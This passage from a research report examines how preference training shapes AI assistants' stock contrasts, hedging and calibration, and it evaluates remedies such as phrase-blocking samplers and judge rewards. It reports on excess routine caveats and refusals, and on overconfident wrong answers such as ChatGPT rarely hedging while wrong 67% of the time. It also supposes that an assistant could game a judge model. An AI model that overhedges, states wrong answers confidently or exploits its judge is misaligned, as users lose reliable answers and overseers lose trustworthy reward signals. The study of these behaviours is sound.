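- the same pairs with every contrast rewritten in plain words, in both chosen and rejected replies
- the same pairs with the contrasts left in and equally small edits made elsewhere

If the model uses the phrase because raters prefer it, use should rise after training on the first and third versions but stay level after the second. If use rises equally after all three, preference training must be promoting the phrase in another way, such as by rewarding longer explanations. The researchers would repeat each run with different random seeds, because two runs on the same data can produce models that write differently. They would measure how many replies contain the contrast, how often it recurs within a reply, and how many uses the context called for. Detecting a rise from 5% to 6.5% of replies would take about 3,800 replies per version, before allowing for differences between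 runs.

The choice of model also matters, because Tülu 3 uses these contrasts so rarely that a real effect could go unnoticed. Zamaraeva and colleagues recommend a model that uses them often and whose training history is public. Olmo 3 may be a good candidate because its data is public and many of its example replies came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. In Peng and colleagues' count, later models from the same two developers, Qwen and DeepSeek, used the Mandarin contrast at the highest rates. Another set of runs with contrasts removed from the example replies would test whether Olmo 3 learned them before preference training began.

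Companies could investigate their own models sooner, because they can inspect the rewards directly. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such an audit of a different habit. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT's replies rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all replies but 66.7% of the mentions. OpenAI compared replies that used creature words with replies to the same training tasks that didn't. The reward for sounding nerdy was higher for the replies with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets.

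The habit then spread to replies outside that personality. OpenAI also found many mentions of goblins in the examples it used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, and it describes how a rewarded habit can enter later training through a model's own output. The causes in the first table are therefore hard to separate, because a habit that began with a reward can later seem to come from example replies.

OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. An audit of "not X but Y" could compare rewards in the same way, but filtering would be harder because many uses are legitimate. Even with creature words, most mentions of frogs turned out to be legitimate, and nearly half of the contrasts that Peng and colleagues examined were corrections the reader needed.

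## Whether preference training makes assistants hedge more or less

Preference training probably makes assistants less likely to express doubt about a particular answer. It is unknown whether this training also adds the routine caveats that users find annoying. Nearly all the evidence in this section comes from model-written replies, but researchers added or asked for many of the hedges in them.

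### Too many caveats, too little doubt

Two common complaints about AI assistants, that they hedge too much and that they sound too sure, seem to contradict each other. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, lists "excessive warnings, disclaimers, or caveats" among the habits that make Claude annoying and less useful. Researchers more often complain about overconfidence. Ulmer and colleagues describe a March 2025 test in which the Columbia Journalism Review asked chatbots to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in only 7.5% of its replies and never declined to answer.

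A single reply can hedge both too little and too much. Suppose a user asks for the maximum daily dose of a painkiller. The assistant states a wrong figure without qualification, then adds, "Always consult a healthcare professional." The topic prompts this caveat, so it would also appear after a correct figure.

| Kind of caution | Example | What it depends on | How raters respond |
|---|---|---|---|
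| Refusal | "I can't help with medical questions." | The topic | They mark it down heavily |
| Routine caveat | "Always consult a healthcare professional." | The topic | No separate figures |
| Doubt about this answer | "I'm not sure of that figure." | How likely the answer is to be right | They tend to mark it down |

*Saying More Than They Know* (2026) notes that earlier work on language models doesn't distinguish performed hesitancy from genuine expressions of doubt.

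Models can also respond to a request for one kind of caution with another. When Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, told models to respond in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way", refusals rose from 3.5% of replies to 24%. A developer who tells an assistant to express more doubt may therefore find that it answers fewer questions.

### How raters treat doubt

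Hosking and colleagues had one group of people check 900 texts, most of them written by models, for ten kinds of error, and another group rate the texts' overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality ratings most. Factual errors, which take more work to spot than refusals, had a much smaller effect.

In a second experiment, the researchers told models to sound assertive or uncertain and hid those instructions from the raters. Raters gave the uncertain replies the lowest quality ratings. Across all replies, assertiveness and quality were strongly correlated (r = 0.68), though that could be because better replies sound more confident.

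The raters' mistakes are better evidence of bias. The researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves and found factual errors that the raters had missed, especially in assertive replies. Raters also reported more factual errors in uncertain replies than in ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer. The raters apparently took doubt as a sign of error.

*Relying on the Unreliable* looked for the same bias in four collections of preference data. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Boosters, such as "definitely", were also slightly more common in rejected texts, so raters preferred plain statements to both hedged and boosted ones.

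Hedged texts won 9% less often than plain ones. Part of this small penalty may have been justified by lower accuracy. When the researchers asked models to express their confidence, 32% of the hedged answers were right, compared with 53% of those with boosters. But training can magnify a small preference. If hedged replies win 91 times for every 100 wins by plain replies, training under the DPO formula from the previous section, with β at 0.1, cuts the odds of a hedge to about 39% of their starting value (0.91¹⁰).

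### Newer reward models still penalize hedges

The same study tested an open reward model with questions about capital cities. The model gave replies with plain openings an average score of 4.03, compared with 0.82 for those with boosters and −1.86 for those with hedges.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested confidence expressed in numbers instead of words, by adding a score from 0 to 10 to each reply. When two replies differed only in this score, the reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the one with higher confidence, even if the reply was bad.

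Work published in 2026 confirms these early results. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including four recent ones with high benchmark scores. They argue that a reward model capable of answering the question should rank replies in this order:

1. a right answer stated directly
2. a right answer with a hedge
3. a wrong answer with a hedge
4. a wrong answer stated directly

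All five reward models scored the direct wrong answer higher than the hedged wrong one. Their accuracy in scoring the right answer above a wrong one also fell by 22.6% on average when the right answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think".

Other biases have changed more than the penalty for doubt. The oldest of the five reward models gave higher scores to long answers, while several newer ones gave them lower scores because their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length. Better data might also reduce the penalty for doubt, but the length results show that a correction can go too far.

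### What changes during training

If raters and reward models penalize doubt, preference training should make hedging less common. *Relying on the Unreliable* compared versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 from different stages of training. When asked to express their confidence, the base models and a fine-tuned GPT-3 used more hedges than boosters. After preference training, the models used more boosters. This suggests that models learn to hedge from human text and that later training suppresses hedging.

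The researchers had to ask for these expressions because models seldom used them otherwise. Nine chat and instruction-following models from 2023 used a hedge or booster in only 5% of their answers when not asked to. The comparison between stages therefore measures how models express confidence on request, not how often an ordinary reply contains a hedge.

Hosking and colleagues found a similar pattern in finished models. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained on a large amount of preference data, sounded more assertive than other models whose replies got the same quality ratings. But it also differed from those models in other ways, so preference training may not be the reason.

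None of these studies counted routine caveats before and after preference training. Those caveats could come from example replies or from deliberate safety training. Raters dislike refusals, so their preferences probably don't cause them, but a rater might still reward a short safety warning. The criteria for LLM judges could also encourage hedging, as UltraFeedback's instruction to "express uncertainty" does.

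### What calibration means

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. When it states its confidence in words, calibration also depends on what readers take those words to mean. If readers take "I'm sure" to mean 95% and "probably" to mean 70%, a calibrated assistant would be right 95% of the time when it says "I'm sure" and 70% of the time when it says "probably".

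| Wording | Answers | Right | Confidence implied | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sure" | 60 | 48 | 95% | 80% | 15 points |
| "Probably" | 40 | 28 | 70% | 70% | 0 points |

The assistant is calibrated when it says "probably" and overconfident when it says "I'm sure". Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers at each confidence level. Here it is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0, or 9 percentage points, which researchers usually write as 0.09.

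The assistant could reduce that error to zero by adding "I'm 76% sure" to every answer, since 76 of the 100 are right. But the phrase would not help users tell which answers to check. This problem shows up in AUROC, which measures how well a signal separates right answers from wrong ones, because identical caveats score 0.5, the same as guessing.

A model can sound surer without becoming less calibrated. Leng and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B six tests, asking for direct answers. Ordinary preference training reduced its calibration error, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy, on four of them. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, the error fell from 0.208 to 0.173. If all of that error was overconfidence, the model's average confidence rose from about 93% to 94%, while its accuracy rose more, from 72% to 76%.

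### Whether uncertainty words track confidence

*Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) found almost no correlation (0.064) between how assertive models' explanations sounded and how certain the models were internally. A model might still use its words consistently in its own way. For example, if it wrote "perhaps" only when it was about 90% confident, a regular user could learn what the word meant.

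Liu and Cohan tested that possibility in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (May 2026). They gave 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions from 11 datasets and told them to use at most one uncertainty marker, such as "perhaps", per sentence when uncertain. To estimate a model's confidence in a sentence, they had the model answer the same question several more times. Another model then counted how many of the new answers contradicted the sentence. If two out of ten did, the confidence was 0.8. They averaged these scores over every sentence with "perhaps" to find the model's usual confidence when it used that word.

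The error columns below show how far that usual confidence was from the model's confidence in new sentences. The ranking columns show how closely the order of the words, from least to most confident, matched between datasets, where 1 means the same order. The last column leaves out sentences without a hedge or booster, which the researchers had treated as one more "word".

| Model | Error, same dataset | Error, different dataset | Ranking agreement | Ranking agreement, marked sentences only |
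|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

The meanings of the hedging words were fairly stable within a dataset but less stable across datasets. For GPT-5, the error rose from 0.11 within a dataset to 0.26 across them. A user who learned what "probably" meant in its answers to history questions could misjudge the word in its answers to medical ones.

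For most models, much of the agreement in ranking disappeared when the unmarked sentences were removed. The presence of a hedge therefore seems to be more informative than the choice between "perhaps" and "probably".

Liu and Cohan also found that different words went with similar levels of confidence. The standard deviation between words, divided by the mean, was between 0.08 and 0.29. They argue that the models' confidence varied enough to allow a wider spread, because it generally ranged from 0 to 1 within a dataset. But a range reflects only the extremes, so a model that was nearly always sure could produce a narrow spread even with that range.

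Another limit of this confidence measure is that it records only whether a model repeats its answer, and a model can repeat a mistake every time. The models also had to be prompted to hedge, so the hedges they produce unprompted may differ.

Results also vary with the setting. Ulmer and colleagues tested five commercial models and found calibration errors as high as 44%. In some cases the models' hedges matched wrong answers and their boosters matched right ones perfectly, but in others the models tended to do the reverse.

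### What developers ask for

Anthropic's constitution treats caveats and doubt separately. Its guidance on helpfulness warns against a "wishy-washy response out of caution when it isn't needed" and against poor answers to medical or legal questions "out of excessive caution". Its guidance on honesty calls for Claude to be calibrated, so that Claude "avoids conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has". By these rules, Claude should drop a routine disclaimer from a simple medical answer but keep an "I'm not sure" that reflects real doubt.

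OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the second version, lists "Express uncertainty" as a guideline and "Do not lie" at a higher level. In the October version of its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promises that customization will never override principles "above the 'guideline' level". Guidelines don't have that protection, so a personalized assistant could express less doubt but still wouldn't be allowed to lie.

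OpenAI updated the rules again in August 2026, adding a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarifying how assistants should handle false premises (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026). A rule about limits can't replace one about uncertainty, because an assistant can state its general limits in every reply without saying whether a particular answer is doubtful.

Both companies want their assistants to show when they are unsure, and Anthropic also explicitly warns against too many caveats. But the penalties researchers found in public reward models would work against these rules if the companies' own reward models had them too.

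### Rewarding doubt only where it fits

Leng and colleagues developed two ways to stop rewarding confidence for its own sake. Both change proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method, and use confidence scores instead of words.

The first method, PPO-M, retrains the reward model. The researchers attach high and low confidence scores to the chosen and rejected replies in existing preference data. They then train the reward model to give chosen replies a higher reward when the confidence score is high, and rejected replies a higher reward when it is low.

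The second, PPO-C, keeps the old reward model but adjusts its scores. It first removes the stated confidence from the reply and scores what remains. It then compares that score, q, with a running average of recent scores, a. If the stated confidence is s, on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward is:

reward = q + 2 × (q − a) × (s − 0.5)

With an average score of 2, the formula gives these rewards:

| Score without the stated confidence | Reward at 90% confidence | Reward at 20% confidence |
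|---|---|---|
| 3 (better than average) | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| 1 (worse than average) | 0.2 | 1.6 |

The assistant gets a higher reward for sounding sure of good replies and unsure of poor ones. Neither method needs correct answers to check against, which makes both easier to use. But both depend on the reward model's scores, so if it scores a wrong answer highly, the assistant still gets a higher reward for sounding confident about it.

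The table compares ordinary PPO with the two methods for Llama 3 8B when it answered directly. Lower calibration error and higher AUROC are better.

| Test | Accuracy, ordinary PPO | Calibration error: ordinary, PPO-M, PPO-C | AUROC: ordinary, PPO-M, PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 91% | 0.07, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.65, 0.61, 0.59 |
| CommonsenseQA | 76% | 0.17, 0.12, 0.05 | 0.58, 0.56, 0.58 |
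| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 47% | 0.43, 0.40, 0.35 | 0.54, 0.58, 0.49 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 11% | 0.88, 0.84, 0.80 | 0.50, 0.57, 0.53 |

Calibration error fell on all four tests, and accuracy changed little. AUROC rose on some tests and fell on others, so the models' confidence didn't reliably get better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Much of the drop in calibration error probably came from lower confidence overall. On GSM8K, the PPO-C model was right about 10% of the time, but its stated confidence was still roughly 90%.

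The PPO-C formula may contribute to this because its reward adjustment changes linearly with the model's stated confidence. If a reply's expected score is above average, the expected reward is highest at 100% confidence, and if it is below average, at 0%, so an intermediate value such as 70% is never the best choice.

When the right answer is known, a squared penalty avoids this problem. The penalty is (s − c)², where s is the confidence the model states, and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected penalty is lowest when the stated confidence matches the answer's real chance of being right. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the expected penalty is 0.21 if the model claims 70%, 0.25 if it claims 50% and 0.30 if it claims 100%. To reward hedges in the same way, a developer would have to give each phrase a value, such as 0.7 for "probably", preferably based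 on how readers interpret it.

Some methods train the wording directly. Ulmer and colleagues describe one by Mielke and colleagues (2022), in which a second model predicts how likely the assistant is to be right. That prediction selects a control signal that sets how much doubt the assistant expresses. But most of the 53 papers Ulmer and colleagues reviewed used only numbers, so there is less evidence about training models to choose the right words.

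Fein and colleagues reduced reward models' penalty for hedges without retraining them. They recorded a reward model's internal activity for many answers with and without a hedge, and averaged the difference. They then removed the matching component from the model's activity whenever it scored a reply. The corrected models still preferred direct answers when they could judge a question correctly, but preferred hedged answers when they would otherwise have picked the wrong one. Average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%.

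A similar correction for labels such as "confidence: high" was less reliable. It raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one reward model, but at the same strength lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. The researchers didn't train an assistant with the corrected scores for hedging, so the effect on replies to users is unknown.

### What companies could reveal

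The companies that make the most widely used assistants keep their preference data and reward models private. Researchers can measure how a finished model hedges, but they can't tell how much of that behaviour came from raters, example replies, written rules or safety training.

A company could settle much of this by giving a model the same questions before and after preference training. It would count refusals, routine caveats and expressions of doubt separately, and compare how often doubt appeared in right and wrong answers. If doubt became rarer only in right answers, users would see fewer hedges, and the remaining ones would be a more reliable sign of a wrong answer.

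## How to change the phrasing and check the result

A user can try to change an assistant's phrasing with a one-sentence instruction. A developer can also edit replies, block phrases as the model writes, or retrain the model. Most of the evidence on these remedies comes from model-written stories, research papers and word games, so their effect on everyday chat is less certain.

### Custom instructions

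ChatGPT and similar assistants let users save instructions that apply to every conversation. In *Most annoying habit, can I make it stop?*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, users shared instructions against lines such as "You're not confused, you're seeking clarity." One user had banned the construction in several places, including the settings and a style guide, and estimated that the ban worked about 75% of the time. Another found that the phrasing sometimes returned mid-conversation and that a reminder helped. An instruction takes only a few minutes to write, but one forum member warned that a long list of bans interferes with the model's task.

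Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, tested word bans by having models play Taboo in Italian, a game in which players describe a word without using any from a forbidden list. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, followed the rules in 34% of its descriptions when the prompt left out the list and in 91% when the prompt included it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did so in 97% when it reasoned before answering and in 72% when it didn't.

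Telling a model not to use a word fails more often when the model was already likely to use it. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave the small model Qwen2.5-7B prompts with an obvious one-word answer and told it not to use that word. The model still used the word 5% of the time when it had less than a 20% chance of appearing without the ban, and 44% of the time when that chance was at least 80%. Naming the word made it more likely to appear in 27% of the cases where the ban failed and 13% of those where it worked, so most failures happened because the ban had too little effect.

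A user could describe the reply they want without naming the phrase: "Start with the answer, and correct me only if I've said something wrong." This also allows useful corrections. The instruction has failed if the habit returns later in the conversation, or if the assistant stops pointing out the user's mistakes.

### An editing pass

A person or a second model can edit each reply before the user sees it. Using a model adds the cost and delay of a second request, and the model can also change the content. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found that models significantly changed the meaning of people's writing even when told to correct only the grammar. An editor should therefore change only the sentences that contain the phrasing, and someone should check that the facts are the same afterward.

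Removing every negation would be a mistake. The essayist Gwern had GPT-4 rewrite prose without negations and described the results in *Abs-E, Or, Speak Only Positively*. "The sky is not green" easily becomes "the sky is blue", but "I looked through the house and didn't see John" has no good equivalent. Listing what was in each room takes longer and still leaves unclear whether John was there. Other rewrites were ugly or too strong. For example, changing "the X-ray shows no fracture" to "the bone is intact" would overstate the evidence, because an X-ray can miss a small fracture. GPT-4 also kept slipping into ChatGPT's style despite instructions to preserve Gwern's. Gwern concluded that such rewording would work best as an occasional suggestion from a style checker.

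Revision can also replace one form of contrast with another, as it did in GPT-6-sol's research papers for Zamaraeva and colleagues. The table gives uses of each form per 1,000 words.

| Form | 2019 sources: draft | 2019 sources: revision | 2026 sources: draft | 2026 sources: revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rather than | 1.98 | 1.84 | 2.24 | 1.89 |
| X, not Y | 1.23 | 1.77 | 1.42 | 1.94 |
| Total | 3.21 | 3.61 | 3.66 | 3.83 |

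The shift happened without a ban, though Zamaraeva and colleagues expect that banning one phrase would have a similar effect.

The researchers checked revisions by Claude models and found that the models seldom replaced one contrast with another in the same sentence. Three of these models removed "rather than" from 158 sentences and put another contrast in its place in only 29. Two of the three also used "X, not Y" more after revising, mostly in new sentences. An editor who checked only the sentences that had contained "rather than" would have missed most of the new contrasts.

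Human authors don't reliably remove "rather than" when they revise, either. Zamaraeva and colleagues compared the first and latest versions of 807 papers from 2026, and found 1,156 changed passages that had gained the phrase and 576 that had lost it. Authors cut the phrase but kept the clause before it in only 86 of those 576. Some authors may have used an assistant to revise.

### Three worked rewrites

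These invented examples show a contrast to delete, a correction to keep and a hedge to replace.

| User's message | Draft reply | Edited reply |
|---|---|---|
| "How do I plan meals for the week?" | "Meal planning isn't a diet, it's a rhythm. Pick three dinners and repeat them." | "Pick three dinners and repeat them." |
| "I've got a cold, so I'm taking some leftover antibiotics." | "Colds come from viruses, not bacteria, so antibiotics won't help." | No change |
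| "My phone got wet and stopped charging. Will the warranty cover it?" | "It may, but I can't be certain." | "Most phone warranties exclude water damage, so it probably won't if the repair shop finds moisture inside." |

In the first reply, nobody had mentioned a diet, and "it's a rhythm" doesn't help the user plan anything. The whole sentence can go.

The second user believes that antibiotics treat colds, so the assistant has to say that they don't. "Colds come from viruses" would be enough only for someone who already knew that antibiotics don't work on viruses.

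The third reply needs to express doubt because the assistant doesn't know what damaged the phone. The edited version gives the reason for the doubt and a way to resolve it. When the only reason is that the assistant is unsure of a fact, "I'm not sure of the date" is still better than a general warning, because the user then knows what to check.

### Blocking phrases as the model writes

In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) developed a way to block stock phrases during generation by changing the sampler, the program that uses the model's probabilities to choose each token.

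1. The developer generates 2,000 pieces of creative writing and compares them with human text to find overused words and phrases. The developer can also add search patterns for constructions such as "It's not X, it's Y".
2. As the model writes, the sampler checks the text for banned patterns.
3. When it finds a complete match, it returns to the first token of the match and multiplies that token's probability by 10^(−10s). The strength, s, runs from 0 (no ban) to 1 (a complete ban).
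4. It chooses again, ignoring tokens that are much less likely than the leading one.
5. If it chooses the same token again, it lets the phrase stand.

The last step lets a banned word through when there is no good alternative. Suppose a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, and at one point "tapestry" has a probability of 99% while the next candidate, "mural", has 0.05%. With s at 0.2, the ban cuts "tapestry" to 0.99%, which is still about 20 times as likely as "mural", so the word stays.

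In a test on the small model Qwen3-4B, a ban on the "not X, but Y" family reduced its use to zero. In separate tests on Gemma 3 12B with 2,000 to 8,000 banned patterns, the sampler removed all of them, and GPT-5 rated the writing slightly higher. Going back to rewrite reduced output per second by 69% with 1,000 banned patterns and by 96% with 8,000. Blocking only a handful of contrasts should slow output much less.

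To avoid the delay, Paech and colleagues also trained the change into the model using final token preference optimization (FTPO). Each time the sampler goes back, it produces a training example containing the text so far, the token that began the banned phrase, and several acceptable alternatives. Training makes the alternatives more likely than the rejected token, stops once they lead by a set margin, and penalizes changes to other tokens. The table compares FTPO with DPO on Gemma 3 12B.

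| Training | Banned patterns | Reduction in their use | Writing quality (0–100) | Variety of vocabulary (original = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 67.8 | 100 |
| FTPO | 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 101 |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 95 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 91 |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 74 |

FTPO removed more of the patterns than DPO and did less damage, but on Llama 3.3 70B it reduced them by only 66%. The tests mainly used creative writing, and models judged the quality.

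Neither the sampler nor FTPO checks whether a contrast is needed. The sampler keeps a phrase when it is much more probable than the alternatives, but a phrase can also be probable because the model habitually produces it. As Peng and colleagues point out, suppression removes appropriate uses along with unnecessary ones. Suppression has failed if the user with a cold no longer learns that antibiotics won't help, or if the model replaces the blocked form with "X, not Y".

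Candussio and colleagues also tried blocking words during generation. With this method, 96% to 98% of Gemma 3 4B's descriptions followed the rules, depending on the version used. Only 56% did when the researchers instead steered the model's internal activity away from the forbidden ideas.

### Edited preference pairs

If an assistant learns to overuse contrasts from raters' choices, developers can add pairs of replies that train it not to. The closest test, in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, targeted five other habits, including vagueness, jargon and excessive length. The researchers rewrote replies to exaggerate a habit, labelled the exaggerated version as worse, and trained reward models further on these pairs. The reward models then disagreed with the majority of human judges 32.5% of the time, down from 39.4%, and their overall score on a general benchmark held steady. Most of the disagreement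 remained, and a better reward model doesn't guarantee that an assistant will write better.

Labelling every contrast as worse would train the reward model to penalize all contrasts, including useful corrections. The reply without the contrast should win for the question about meals, but the reply that keeps the correction should win for the one about antibiotics. Peng and colleagues propose training on matched edits but haven't tested it. Most of the effort would go into writing and checking thousands of pairs, then retraining. The method has failed if the reward model scores the reply without a contrast higher in both cases. It has also failed if the model has only learned to recognize edited text, so the winning replies should include equally small edits.

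### A reward for contrasts that are needed

The most direct remedy is to have a judge model review the whole conversation, apply the decision tree to each contrast, and lower the reward for unneeded ones. The judge should also lower the reward when a reply leaves a user's mistake uncorrected, or the assistant could score well by never correcting anyone. For hedges, the equivalent is calibrated training, which rewards confidence only when it is justified.

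Peng and colleagues' work supports only part of this plan. Claude could sort needed contrasts from unneeded ones when it had the tree, but none of the studies here trained an assistant on such labels. Even an imperfect judge could do much better than a ban. Suppose a model writes 100 contrasts, of which 46 are needed, about the share in Peng and colleagues' sample. A judge that classified 80% of each kind correctly would penalize about 43 of the 54 unneeded contrasts and about 9 of the needed ones, while a ban would penalize all 100.

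This remedy takes the most work, because a judge must assess every training reply and people must make regular checks. The assistant could also learn to exploit the judge by raising an idea only to deny it: "You might think of meal planning as a diet. It isn't, it's a rhythm." The first sentence seems to make the denial relevant, though the user never mentioned a diet. The judge should therefore check whether anything outside the assistant's own set-up makes the denied idea plausible.

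### An acceptance check

To test any remedy, a developer should give the old and new versions the same prompts several times each, because wording varies between attempts. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) collected up to ten replies from each of 18 models to each of 112 writing tasks. It combined four measures of stock writing into one score, but the full ranking changed in all 500 trials with random weights, so it also reported each measure separately. A developer should also report the results of the checks below separately, because in a combined score a drop in contrasts could hide a loss of accuracy.

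| Check | What failure looks like |
|---|---|
| Count every form of contrast, including those that run across two sentences, per 1,000 words and per reply. | One form becomes rarer but the total doesn't fall, or the total per reply falls only because replies are shorter. |
| Give the assistant messages that contain a mistake. | The reply states the right fact but leaves the user's mistake standing, or ignores it. |
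| Ask questions with known answers and compare hedges on right and wrong ones. | Wrong answers lose their hedges, or right answers gain routine ones. |
| Compare accuracy on the same questions. | More answers change from right to wrong than from wrong to right. |
| Have many readers compare whole conversations. | Readers see no improvement, or prefer the new version but accept more wrong answers. |

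Small differences in accuracy can be due to chance. If 30 of 1,000 answers change from right to wrong and 20 change the other way, the net loss of one percentage point isn't statistically reliable. If 60 change from right to wrong and 20 change the other way, the net loss is four points, which is clearly reliable.

The last check needs many readers because people differ in which contrasts annoy them, and it needs whole conversations because repetition doesn't show up in a single reply. In Roongta and colleagues' public vote, each model was in only 142 to 181 comparisons, and the results were too noisy to confirm or contradict the ranking. Comparing two versions is easier. With 100 independent votes, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, and with 400 it is about five. The developer should record which text each reader saw. Roongta and colleagues' older votes lack that record,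 so nobody can tell which features readers were reacting to.

The developer should repeat all five checks after each model update. The forum user whose ban worked 75% of the time also reported that updates sometimes stopped it from working.
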